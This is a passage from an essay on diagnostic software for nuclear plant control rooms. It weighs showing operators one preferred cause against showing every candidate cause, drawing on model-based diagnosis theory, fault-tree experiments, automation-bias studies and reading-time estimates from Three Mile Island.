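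Three Mile Island is slightly weaker evidence about the effects of stress than the 1985 event, because its crew was both stressed and badly trained, and either could explain why they missed the stuck valve. The operator in 1985 had training that emphasized the relief valve, but in a hectic control room he still attributed the pressure drop to other things. His case supports the claim that stressed operators overlook causes, but it covers only one person over 24 seconds and doesn't show how often this happens.

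If a crew is unprepared, the display has to supply the knowledge they lack, but a filtered display can do this. A ranking based on incident reports would have placed the relief valve high after 1977, and a display of the top few causes would have included it. But the organisations best placed to write the ranking had those reports and did not act on them. A designer who took priorities from Babcock & Wilcox or the NRC in 1978 could easily have put the valve near the bottom. Hanna and colleagues' argument still holds in this form, because an unfiltered list would have protected the crew from a bad ranking.

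The case for an unfiltered list is weaker if operators miss a stuck valve because of stress. An operator who knows about the valve but is thinking of something else needs a reminder that he will notice. In 1985 the correct reading was on a wall a few feet away, and the operator did not turn to look. Adding the stuck valve to a display would have helped him if it had been one of three lines in front of him, but perhaps not if it had been one of 40.

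## How many explanations are there, and can a system list them all?

An operator may see three lines or 40, depending on how many explanations the software can find. Researchers worked out the mathematics for identifying candidate causes in the 1980s, mostly using electronic circuits as examples, but it applies to any equipment whose normal behaviour engineers can describe.

### From readings to causes

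*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts with a description of how each component behaves when it works, so engineers need not list the ways it can fail. The software predicts the readings as if every component were working and compares them with the real ones. If they disagree, at least one of the components used in the prediction must be faulty.

Suppose pump A sends water down two pipes, with flow meter B on one and flow meter C on the other. The pump is switched on, but both meters read zero. If the pump and meter B were both working, meter B would show a flow. So {A, B} is a conflict, a set of components that cannot all be working. {A, C} is a conflict for the same reason.

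A diagnosis has to include at least one component from every conflict, or it would leave some reading unexplained. Three components allow eight combinations of working and faulty, and five of them meet this requirement: {A}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. Reiter keeps only the minimal diagnoses, which contain no unnecessary fault. This rules out {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, because a failed pump alone explains both readings. That leaves {A} and {B, C}, so either the pump has failed or both meters have.

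De Kleer and Williams (1987) independently built a program on the same idea, described in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*. Their example is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders, in which one output reads 10 instead of 12 and the other correctly reads 12. The five components allow 32 combinations of working and faulty parts, but the program finds only four minimal diagnoses, two with a single fault and two with a pair. The wrong output alone would give three single-fault diagnoses. One of these blames a multiplier that feeds both adders, but if only that multiplier were faulty, both outputs would probably be wrong. The correct output therefore rules it out as the only fault. It could still be faulty together with either of two other components, so two pairs replace one single fault and the list grows from three to four.

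The program then looks for the measurement most likely to narrow the list. In this circuit, that measurement is the output of another multiplier, where a reading of 4 would leave one minimal diagnosis and a reading of 6 would leave three. Closing the block valve and watching the pressure would have been a comparable test at Three Mile Island.

A display of every minimal diagnosis still leaves out some explanations. In the pump example, it omits the case in which the pump has failed and meter B is also broken. In that case, an operator who restarted the pump would see meter B still at zero and might conclude that the repair had failed. If the model describes only normal behaviour, the omission loses no information, because adding faults to the minimal diagnoses recovers the full list. But many models also describe how components fail, and then adding a fault to a diagnosis can produce a set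 that no longer explains the readings. For example, a relief valve stuck open explains a falling pressure, but if a block valve in the same line is also stuck shut, nothing escapes, so the two faults together do not explain the reading.

### How fast the list grows

The two conflicts in the pump example share a component, which keeps the list short. Now suppose a plant has six conflicts of three components each, and no component appears in more than one conflict. A minimal diagnosis takes one component from each conflict, so there are 3^6 = 729 minimal diagnoses. If the display also included diagnoses with unnecessary faults, each conflict could contribute any of the seven combinations of one or more of its components, and the total would be 7^6 = 117,649.

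If the six conflicts shared one component, such as a power supply, the list would be much shorter. A fault in the power supply would explain all six conflicts by itself. Every other diagnosis would combine one of the two remaining components from each conflict, which gives 2^6 = 64 more diagnoses and 65 in all. Each of those 64 needs six faults at once, so most engineers would check the power supply first.

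De Kleer and Williams report that a few minimal diagnoses are usually enough to explain the symptoms. But Stern, Kalech and colleagues observe in *How Many Diagnoses Do We Need?* that diagnosis programs can return very large sets, and they call it meaningless to present hundreds of diagnoses to the person who has to repair the system. Both could be right, since the number depends on the equipment. Circuit designers deliberately limit how components interact, and de Kleer and Williams's program relies on this to run efficiently. But in a reactor's primary loop, almost everything affects the pressure, so one unexpected pressure reading could produce a conflict of 40 components, and therefore 40 single-fault diagnoses.

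Reiter's method finds diagnoses with fewer faults first, so a designer can stop the search at a chosen number of faults. This works well for the shared power supply, where a search limited to two faults finds only one of the 65 diagnoses. But with six separate conflicts, a search limited to five faults would find none. At Three Mile Island, the valves in both auxiliary feedwater lines were closed and the relief valve was stuck open, a combination that a program limited to two faults could not have listed.

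An operator may also have less to read than the number of diagnoses suggests. The 729 diagnoses fit into six lines, each naming three components, one of which has failed. Stern and colleagues suggest another way to condense a long list, by combining the diagnoses into an estimate of how likely each component is to be faulty. For 18 components this takes 18 lines, but it hides which faults go together. If there is a 60% chance that the pump (A) has failed and a 40% chance that the two meters (B and C) have failed instead, the display would show 60% for A, 40% for B and 40% for C. An operator could not tell from these figures that B and C are either both broken or both working.

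For some models, no program can produce the list. Reiter's method repeatedly checks whether a set of statements is consistent, and in first-order logic, the general language he uses, no procedure can do this in every case. A program can always check consistency for logic circuits, linear equations, and Hanna and colleagues' description of the reactor, which has 22 components and a finite range of readings. For models like these, the practical limits are computing time and the length of the list.

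### Many derivations of one cause

Derivations multiply in the same way. If a conclusion depends on ten steps, each of which the software can support in two independent ways, there are 2^10 = 1,024 complete derivations. Cabalar and Muñiz (2023), in *Model Explanation via Support Graphs*, illustrate this with a row of firing squads. A captain signals two riflemen to fire, the captain on the next hill hears either shot and signals her own riflemen, and so on down the row. With ten squads, the program needs only 41 facts and rules and reaches 31 conclusions, but it has 1,024 explanations. All of them start from the first captain's signal, so an operator who had read one would learn nothing more about the original cause from the others.

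Hanna and colleagues' program produced only two derivations for its feedwater advice because it has few rules and only the pump trip step could be supported in more than one way. More detailed models would produce more. If a derivation uses five readings, and each can come from either of two sensors, the choice of sensors alone gives 2^5 = 32 derivations. Adding backup sensors for safety would therefore lengthen a display that lists every derivation.

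Their program may not have produced quite every derivation either. The solver simplifies the rules before it starts, and Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that some explanation graphs, or links within them, might be missing as a result. Trieu and colleagues later avoided this problem with a tool called exp(ASP), which marks the facts so that the solver leaves the rules that use them intact.

Cabalar and Muñiz would let the user ask for one explanation, several or all, or set conditions for which ones to prefer. This seems sensible for derivations, because the alternatives often repeat the same cause. It is riskier for diagnoses, because each one the user does not request is a different account of what has failed.

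### Faults that happen in sequence

A set of faults does not record their order or how many times each occurred. A relief valve that has stuck once and closed again may still be usable, while one that has stuck three times probably is not, but both give the same set. *Supporting Decision-Making in Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems by Model-Based Temporal Techniques* (Lamperti, Trerotola and Zanella, 2024) therefore treats each candidate cause as a sequence of faults that can include repeats.

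There are many more candidate explanations if each one is a sequence of faults rather than a set. Three possible faults can form eight sets but 364 sequences of up to five faults, because order and repetition count. If a fault can recur without changing any reading, a sequence can be any length, so the list of explanations is infinite.

A program can still describe an infinite list with a regular expression, a compact pattern that every sequence on the list fits. In an example from Lamperti and colleagues, the pattern v(uuu | w)v means that fault v happened first, then either fault u three times or fault w once, and then fault v again. A diagnosis without order would give only {u, v} and {v, w}. An asterisk allows any number of repeats, including none, so vu\*w means v, then any number of u's, then w.

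Lamperti and colleagues argue that the order of faults helps people understand what happened, though they accept that an infinite set of explanations is difficult to display. Operators would also have to learn the notation. Two of the three algorithms they timed had serious trouble with complexity, and only the third, a hybrid of those two, looked practical. The work concerns diagnosis after the event, such as when a system has suddenly halted, so it suits an investigator or a repair team better than a crew with minutes to act.

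### What the explanation tools did next

Ly Ly Trieu and Tran Cao Son, two of the four people who wrote the 2020 nuclear paper, later developed a series of explanation tools with other colleagues, gradually moving away from showing everything.

Exp(ASP), from 2021, reduces the number of assumptions in an explanation. An explanation needs assumptions when its reasons would otherwise run in a circle. In the water tank example, the answer set with the leak contains such a circle: the tank is leaking because the gauge is not broken, and the gauge is not broken because the tank is leaking. The tool breaks the circle by taking "the gauge is not broken" as an assumption. A set of assumptions is minimal if the explanation needs every assumption in it.

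This assumption could be the most useful line in the derivation because it points to the rival cause. With a note that the diagnosis assumes a working gauge, the operator would know what to check. Whether such a note appears depends on how the programmers wrote the rules. *exp(ASPc)* (Trieu, Son and Balduccini, 2021) extends the tool to programs in which the solver chooses between options, and its graphs mark a statement as chosen to be true or false. Both versions build explanation graphs from every available line of support.

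A later tool, xASP2, draws a single graph unless the user asks for others. Alviano, Trieu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*. They designed it to look for the smallest set of assumptions and then give each statement exactly one reason. They tried it on a commercial program with 420 rules and 651 facts that should have had one answer set but had two. In about 15 seconds, xASP2 explained a statement that nobody had expected to be true. The explanation used only 30 of the rules and 11 of the facts.

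This is a large saving for a programmer looking for a mistake, but the graph still has 65 statements and 87 links, which is a lot for a crew to follow during an emergency. Alviano and colleagues present xASP2 partly as a debugging tool, so it is weak evidence that Trieu and Son changed their minds about operators. It does show that, for large programs, they found it workable to show one explanation by default and others on request. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that the available tools often handle particular kinds of question and may not cover everything users want explained.

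### Failures outside the model

A list of "all" explanations contains only those the model allows. How many it leaves out depends on the kind of model the engineers build.

A model of normal behaviour can cover failures that nobody foresaw. Engineers need to describe only what a relief valve should do, which is to close when the pressure drops far enough. If the pressure then keeps falling, the valve, the pressure gauge and the other components behind the prediction form a conflict. The valve appears among the diagnoses even if nobody imagined it could stick. This is a better argument for an exhaustive display than the one Hanna and colleagues give, because nobody needs to have written a rule for the failure. But their own program does contain such a rule. A list from a model of normal behaviour would also include the spray valve, the gauge and much of the pipework, and would not show the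 operator what any of them was doing wrong.

Such a model still misses anything its builders left out of the plant description. Suppose the pipe in the pump example is blocked between the pump and the point where it divides, and the model does not include that stretch as a component. The software will still return {A} and {B, C}, which are the only diagnoses in the model, and both are wrong. The operator may check the pump and both meters before doubting the list. Without a list that looked complete, the operator might have thought of the pipe sooner.

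Components can also cause a failure together even when each one meets its specification. Kuhn and de Kleer, in *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, call this an interaction fault. They point out that adding every possible interaction to the model works only if engineers already know all the possible faults. It would also make the model much larger. For example, the 22 components in Hanna and colleagues' program form 231 pairs and 1,540 groups of three.

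Mistakes in the model are worse than gaps in the software's reasoning. De Kleer and Williams note that if their program fails to work out some predictions, it finds fewer conflicts and so rules out fewer candidates, but it never rules out a correct one. A false rule in the model, such as "any leak lowers the water level in the pressuriser", can make the program rule out the true diagnosis.

Some models contain only specific faults, each with its own expected pattern of readings. If an unmodelled failure matches none of these patterns, the software returns nothing, which at least warns the operator that the model doesn't cover the failure. An unmodelled failure that resembles a modelled fault is more dangerous, because the software returns a plausible wrong answer.

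### What an "unknown fault" tells an operator

Engineers can add an "unknown fault" mode to each component. This mode makes no predictions, so no reading can contradict it. Software that has ruled out every known fault of the relief valve can then still report that the valve is behaving abnormally. An operator could use that report to close the block valve without knowing exactly what had gone wrong inside the relief valve.

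A mode attached to a component cannot represent a missing pipe or an interaction between healthy components. To cover these, the list needs an entry for the whole plant that means "none of the causes listed here". No reading can rule this entry out, so the operator learns very little from seeing it unless the software can estimate how likely it is.

The estimate can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial probability of each cause by the chance that it would produce the observed readings, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose there are 100 possible patterns of readings. Because an unknown fault could produce any of them, the software gives it a one in 100 chance of producing each pattern. The table shows the final probability of an unknown fault for two initial probabilities.

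| Chance that a known cause would produce these readings | Unknown fault, if it starts at 1% | Unknown fault, if it starts at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 9% |

When the known causes fit the readings badly, the probability of an unknown fault rises from 1% to 50%, and the operator has good reason to distrust the rest of the list. But if an unmodelled failure produces ordinary-looking readings, that probability falls to almost nothing, and the operator gets little warning that a convincing explanation is wrong.

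The starting probability is also close to a guess, because nobody can count unidentified failures. In the second row, changing this probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the result from an even chance to one in 11. A display could avoid false precision by leaving out the percentage and showing only that no known cause fits the readings well. Either way, the operator learns that the diagnosis may be wrong, but not what has failed or what to do. The operator therefore also needs support that does not depend on a list of causes.

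### Models that learn from data

Diagnosis models that learn from examples have a similar problem, and their output can make it harder to notice. Serious faults are rare, so the training data contain few examples of them and none of a fault that has never happened. A typical classifier scores each fault in its training data and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100%, even when the real fault is not in that data.

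A classifier can assign its leading answer a higher probability as the readings become less familiar. Suppose three known faults receive scores of 4, 1 and 0. The usual way to convert scores to probabilities is to raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide each result by the total, which gives the first fault about 94%. If a new kind of failure pushes the readings twice as far from normal and the scores double to 8, 2 and 0, the first fault gets 99.7%, although the classifier has never seen readings like these. Not every classifier behaves this way, but the example is consistent with Cho and Lee's warning that learned models can be unpredictable outside their training data.

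Designers can add a separate check that compares new readings with the training data and raises a warning when they differ too much. Like the "unknown fault" entry, this check will catch a strange-looking failure more easily than one that resembles a familiar fault. The warning also has to reach the operator, and a language model that must return a single plant state cannot pass it on.

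## What do people overlook when the display leaves causes out?

A display that omits a cause does little harm if the operator thinks of that cause anyway. Psychologists have tested how well people fill such gaps, using the example of a car that won't start. Other researchers have studied what people do when software gives them only one answer, and it is wrong.

### A diagram with missing branches

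In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches and lists particular causes under each. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. The full tree was shown to 93 college students, a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches to 29, and one without the battery, fuel and engine branches to 26. The students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for. The instructions warned all of them that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

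Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting, ignition and mischief branches together. Students who did not see those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14%.

That is close to the answer they would have given if the missing branches had not existed. Without those branches, the full-tree estimates add up to 61.1%, and "all other problems" makes up 7.8 of those 61.1 points, or 12.8%. The table gives the same calculation for each group.

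| Who judged, and what was missing | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the shortened tree | If they forgot the missing branches | If they allowed for them fully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students; no starting, ignition or mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 46.8% |
| Students; no battery, fuel or engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; no starting, ignition or mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 44.1% |

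The mechanics were professionals with about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but they did a little better than that suggests. The mechanics closed about a third of the gap between forgetting the missing branches and allowing for them fully, while students with the same tree closed 4% of it. Even so, the mechanics gave the missing causes about half the weight they should have. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so chance may account for some of the difference between mechanics and students. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not correct fully.

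An error of this size can change what someone checks next. Suppose a driver has the first shortened tree and has ruled out the battery and the fuel system. The students' estimates for that tree leave 11.6 points for the engine and 14 for "all other problems", so the driver would think there was a 55% chance that the cause was outside the tree. On the full-tree estimates, the chance is 86%. The driver might well spend the next few minutes checking the engine, and a plant operator in the same position may not have time to do that.

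A second study replicated the result and found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought a starting failure of any kind was less likely. In a plant this would matter most before an alarm sounds, when the crew are deciding whether an odd reading deserves attention.

Even a complete list can still distort judgment. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. A display with three lines about feedwater and one about the relief valve could draw attention to feedwater merely because of how the programmers divided up the faults.

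### Why the gap goes unnoticed

The students' low estimates would have been sensible if they assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether this assumption explained the estimates by giving people cover stories that made the tree more or less credible. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although people had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree should contain.

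The main reason was availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind. People are reminded only of the causes whose branches are on the page. Ambiguity also contributed, because some causes fit more than one branch. A person might think of a corroded cable between the battery and the starter and count it under "battery" because there is no "starting system" branch.

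Of the two, availability is more dangerous in a control room, because an operator who never thinks of a stuck relief valve will not check it, while one who files it under "pressure control" still has it in mind and may. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the danger somewhat, since part of the "missing" probability may belong to causes people did think of.

Credibility could still matter more in a plant than it did in the laboratory. Students have little reason to believe that a psychologist's diagram is complete, but an operator who has seen the software give correct diagnoses for years has more reason to assume that its list contains the true cause.

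Some designers add an "unknown fault" entry to a list of candidate causes. This would probably do little to make an operator search for other causes unless the display also gave a reason to think the listed ones fit badly. Everyone in the car experiment had a line for "all other problems" and a warning that the named branches were incomplete, but they still assigned most of the omitted causes' probability to the causes they could see.

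### Thinking of causes without help

These percentages do not measure how many causes people thought of. A student who attributed 14% to "all other problems" might have thought of no missing causes, or of five that all seemed rare. One real count comes from the operator at Davis-Besse in 1985, who thought of two causes in 24 seconds. Both were events he already knew about, which fits the idea that people start with whatever comes to mind most easily.

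Time pressure probably shortens the list of causes operators think of, although the evidence is indirect. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure* reports that people in visual search experiments made worse decisions when hurried. Software advice reduced this effect only if it came after they had made their own assessment. Even then, people and software together mostly did worse than the software alone. Searching a picture for a target differs from thinking of reasons for a pressure drop, but if the finding about order carries over, showing a diagnosis at once loses some of the benefit of having an operator, and making the operator think first takes time.

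### When the only answer is wrong

A preferred-only display shows only one cause. If that cause is wrong, the operator has to both reject the software's answer and think of a better one. Operators are less likely to do this because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other evidence.

The tests closest to plant work use AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor fails, an alarm sounds. The participant then has to identify the fault and order the right repair while controlling the affected system by hand. Readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, so researchers can record what each person looked at.

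In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students on the simulation and split them into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The other three had software that named the fault. For one of these groups it also listed the necessary actions, and for another it carried them out after the participant agreed. The researchers told participants in these three groups that the software was reliable but not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis. In the main experiment, the software gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

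| | Wrong answers with software | Wrong answers without software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults the software diagnosed correctly | About 0% | About 9% |
| The fault it misdiagnosed | 43% (18 of 42 people) | 7% (1 of 14 people) |

The unaided group did well on the fault that the software got wrong, so the fault was not especially hard. Most of the people who got it wrong with the software would probably have got it right on their own.

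On these figures, the software would still reduce the total number of mistakes as long as it was right more than about 80% of the time. Suppose a plant has 1,000 faults, the software diagnoses 950 of them correctly, and people behave as they did in the experiment. They would make about 21 mistakes with the software and about 89 without it. But all 21 would be among the 50 faults that the software misdiagnosed, where unaided people would make only about four. A designer who worries about a particular rare fault might therefore decide against the software even though it reduces the total.

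The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that unaided operators would find the 50 faults easy to diagnose. The second assumption is doubtful for an unanticipated failure. The students had just learned the nine malfunctions that could occur, and the misdiagnosed fault was one of them. The crew at Three Mile Island had no diagnostic software to mislead them and still took more than two hours to close the block valve.

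People can also trust software too little. In a signal detection task in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants had about as much confidence in themselves as in the software, even though the software performed significantly better. A designer who responds to automation bias by making operators more suspicious of the software may therefore lose some of its benefit on the 950 ordinary faults.

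### How often people follow bad advice

The proportion of people who accept a wrong diagnosis varies widely, even within the same simulation. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that 74% of 23 engineering students accepted one. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 students, 20% of those who had never seen the software fail accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had seen it give one earlier in the session.

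After a single failure, participants' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking almost all the necessary readings even after that. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The later experiment supports this for instructions, since every participant had received a warning. The conclusion about training now looks too strong, if training includes letting people see the software fail.

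However, experiencing one kind of software failure does not necessarily protect people against another. Bahner and colleagues exposed half of their students to faults for which the software raised no alarm. Afterwards, these students watched the system more closely when no alarm was sounding, but they were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

The same experiment suggests that when software returns nothing, operators may not realize that a failure is outside its model. When the software first missed a fault in the main test, 80% of the students who had not seen this happen in training failed to notice before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had. The danger is smaller in plants, where separate alarms would often sound anyway. But operators who are used to getting output from the software may take a lack of output to mean that nothing is wrong.

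In the second AutoCAMS experiment, people who had received 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept a wrong one than people who had received five. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013), however, gives long runs of correct advice as one reason that operators rely too much on automation. The experimental session lasted about two hours at most, which is too short to represent years of reliable service in a plant.

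Newer work finds much the same overall pattern. *Automated Decision Aids* (Loft, 2023) reports that people who used software to look for potential collisions in an air traffic control task were more accurate than unaided people when the software was right and made more errors when it was wrong. The software in the AutoCAMS experiments followed a script, so the results are weak evidence about how operators would respond to an AI model that can also give reasons for its diagnosis. Fluent reasons could make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive, or they could contain a false step that the operator notices.

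### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Making people check may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had skipped part of the check.

Students who caught the error looked at each reading for longer than they had during earlier faults, while those who missed it took no longer than usual, as if they were completing a routine.

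In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people had accepted it, and five of them had opened all the readings they needed. Four of the five could not report the readings correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the software's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one person remembered the contradictory readings and followed the software anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had seen.

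These numbers are too small to support a precise estimate, but they make it hard to believe that access to the evidence is enough for operators to catch errors. Although a derivation on the screen gives operators something to check, those who expect it to be right may read every line without noticing that one is false.

### Naming the fault or naming the action

Software can give a single diagnosis or a single recommendation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared the two in a flight simulator. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches in which ice formed on the wings or tail. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the icing condition (in plant terms, a candidate cause), and nine had a command display that also recommended a response.

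Both the status display and the command display helped pilots when the information was right, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. According to Manzey and colleagues, many of the mistakes came from following the aid when it contradicted what the pilots could feel of the aircraft's behavior. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers in high-risk fields, including process control, may do better with status displays unless they can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

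The AutoCAMS results do not show the same advantage. A wrong diagnosis misled 43% of the students who received only the diagnosis, 50% of those who also received a list of actions, and 36% of those whose software carried out the actions. Each group had 14 students, so the groups differed by only one or two people, and the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The task also made an effect unlikely, because each fault had its own repair. Anyone who accepted the wrong diagnosis would order the wrong repair, whether or not the software recommended it.

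In a plant, the link between cause and action is often looser. Several causes may call for the same action, so an operator who believes the wrong cause may still do the right thing. Sarter and Schroeder's result is a reason to show the cause along with the recommendation, so that operators can judge whether the cause justifies the recommendation. But a status display can also name the wrong cause, and in their study inaccurate status displays did harm.

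### Would a list of causes have helped?

The wrong-advice experiments described here compared one answer with no answer, or one kind of answer with another. They found a drawback to showing only the preferred cause, but none tested a display that named two or three rival causes, so they don't show that a longer list would avoid the problem.

A short list of possible diagnoses might help. For the hardest AutoCAMS faults, the readings fit two diagnoses, and participants had to adjust the controls and watch the response to tell which was correct. The group with the most automated software often skipped this step, although they usually looked at the readings. Their display named only one diagnosis, so nothing on it reminded them to rule out the other. Listing both would have made the reason for the extra step obvious.

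Showing a rival cause could also change how the operator uses a reading. An operator with one diagnosis in mind tends to ask whether the reading is consistent with it, and it often is, but one with two has to ask which fits better. The car experiments suggest that people give more weight to a cause when they see it named, but the participants only estimated percentages and didn't have to act on them. An operator who reads a cause and considers it possible still has to check it. The students who opened the contradictory readings but missed what they meant could presumably have overlooked an extra line of text too, especially in a long list.

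Most of the participants were students, which limits how far the numbers apply to plants. Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who operate such systems, but a plant operator has years of experience and works in a crew. Neither experience nor a crew fully protects against these errors. The mechanics underestimated missing causes, the pilots followed wrong advice, and the 2010 review found automation bias in experts and in teams. The direction of the effect probably carries over to plants, but the results, which ranged from 5% to 74% in one simulation, vary too much to predict its size.

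The simulation also differs from a plant in how clearly the readings contradict a wrong diagnosis. In AutoCAMS the contradiction was obvious to anyone who paid attention, which may be why only one person noticed it and still followed the software. When readings are ambiguous, as the hot discharge pipe was at Three Mile Island, operators can pay full attention and still dismiss the correct diagnosis. A display that names a rival diagnosis would probably help most in such cases.

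## What does a long list cost an operator who is short of time?

Reading one rival diagnosis takes an operator a few seconds, but reading every diagnosis may take longer than the operator has. An operator who runs out of time halfway down a list is no better off than one whose display left out the other half. This is the main argument for a preferred-only display. In an emergency, operators have more information than they can attend to, and a crew may never get to the true cause if it is listed thirtieth.

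### Alarm floods

The Three Mile Island crew had far more information than they could use. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones or pick out the important ones. The control room's alarm printer fell more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point, losing part of the record. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms at the design stage but never solved the problem. An operator complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing.

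An explosion and fires occurred at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave the operators no overview of the process, and the number of alarms made their response less effective. They tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

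Alarms can take up much of an operator's time even when nothing serious is wrong. *Data in context* (Müller, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2001 figure of about 50 alarms an hour for operators in the process industries. If each took 30 seconds to deal with, alarms would fill 25 minutes of every hour.

Müller and colleagues also review research on information overload. Extra information helps many people up to a point, after which they start to ignore or misuse it. They then take longer and decide less well, especially under time pressure, and some put off deciding. When there is a lot of information to choose from, people also look more selectively for evidence that supports what they already believe. This is a problem for an exhaustive display, because an operator who is sure the relief valve has closed could probably find several causes in a list of 40 that fit that belief.

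However, an alarm reports a single abnormal reading, whereas one candidate cause can explain dozens of alarms. At Three Mile Island, a line saying that the relief valve was stuck open would have made the flood of alarms easier to understand. Operators' experience with alarms is good evidence against long lists that give every item the same prominence, but it is no evidence against showing three causes instead of one.

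### A time budget

Emergency injection started 122 seconds into the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators made their most damaging mistake when they throttled it at 279 seconds, so there were 157 seconds in which an explanation could have changed their minds.

An operator who reads 240 words a minute, roughly an adult's pace for ordinary prose, takes 10 seconds to read a 40-word explanation.

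| Explanations | Reading time | Compared with 157 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 127 seconds to spare |
| 12 | 2 minutes | 37 seconds to spare |
| 729 | 2 hours 1½ minutes | About 46 times too long |

The largest number is the count of minimal diagnoses for six separate conflicts of three components each. Hanna and colleagues' program identified the stuck valve at 16 seconds. An operator who had started reading 729 explanations at that moment would have finished at about 6:02 a.m., after more than a third of the water in the primary loop had escaped. (That is still 20 minutes before the crew actually closed the block valve.)

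The operator could read 15 explanations in 157 seconds, so they would not reach a true cause listed thirtieth in time. In another incident, at Davis-Besse in 1985, the operator began closing the block valve 24 seconds after the relief valve stuck, enough time to read two explanations. Derivan's crew took about 20 minutes in 1977, enough time to read 120.

These figures cover only reading time. If the operator also needs 20 seconds to compare each explanation with the instruments, 157 seconds is enough for only five explanations.

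The length of each entry matters as much as the number of entries. A short derivation takes about forty words, but "relief valve stuck open" takes one second to read, and an operator could read thirty such entries in half a minute. The crew at Three Mile Island would also have needed a warning about the indicator light, but even with that added, "relief valve stuck open; light shows command only; pressure still falling" is only 11 words and takes less than three seconds to read. Limited time therefore rules out a long list of derivations much more clearly than it rules out a moderately long list of causes.

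### When an extra line saves time

Each fault added to the display delays every crew that reads it but helps only the crews whose plant has that fault. In the earlier example, three faults give identical readings, and the cause is fault A 90 times in 100, fault B nine times and fault C once. Suppose each extra line takes 10 seconds to read, and a crew loses 20 minutes if the display leaves out the true cause. The table adds a fault D, which is the cause once in 1,000 times.

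| Line added | Reading time over 100 incidents | Time saved over 100 incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault B | 1,000 seconds | 10,800 seconds |
| Fault C | 1,000 seconds | 1,200 seconds |
| Fault D | 1,000 seconds | 120 seconds |

A line saves time overall only if the probability of its cause is greater than the time it takes to read divided by the delay it prevents. Here that threshold is 10 divided by 1,200, or one in 120. The line for fault B easily meets it, the line for fault C only just does, and the line for fault D takes crews about eight times as much time as it saves. Most lines in an exhaustive display would probably be more like the one for fault D.

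The threshold depends heavily on the assumed reading time and delay. If each line takes one second to read, a cause is worth listing at a probability of only one in 1,200. If omitting the cause would delay the crew by two hours and 22 minutes, as at Three Mile Island, a line that takes 10 seconds to read is worth adding at a probability of about one in 850.

Adding up seconds also treats them all as equally valuable. A hundred crews who each lose 10 seconds over a leaking pump may suffer no harm, while a 20-minute delay by one crew may destroy the reactor. The President's Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be refurbished, and more if it could not. Adding up seconds is a reasonable guide for ordinary faults, but it undervalues a line about a rare and disastrous one.

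### Experts who do not compare options

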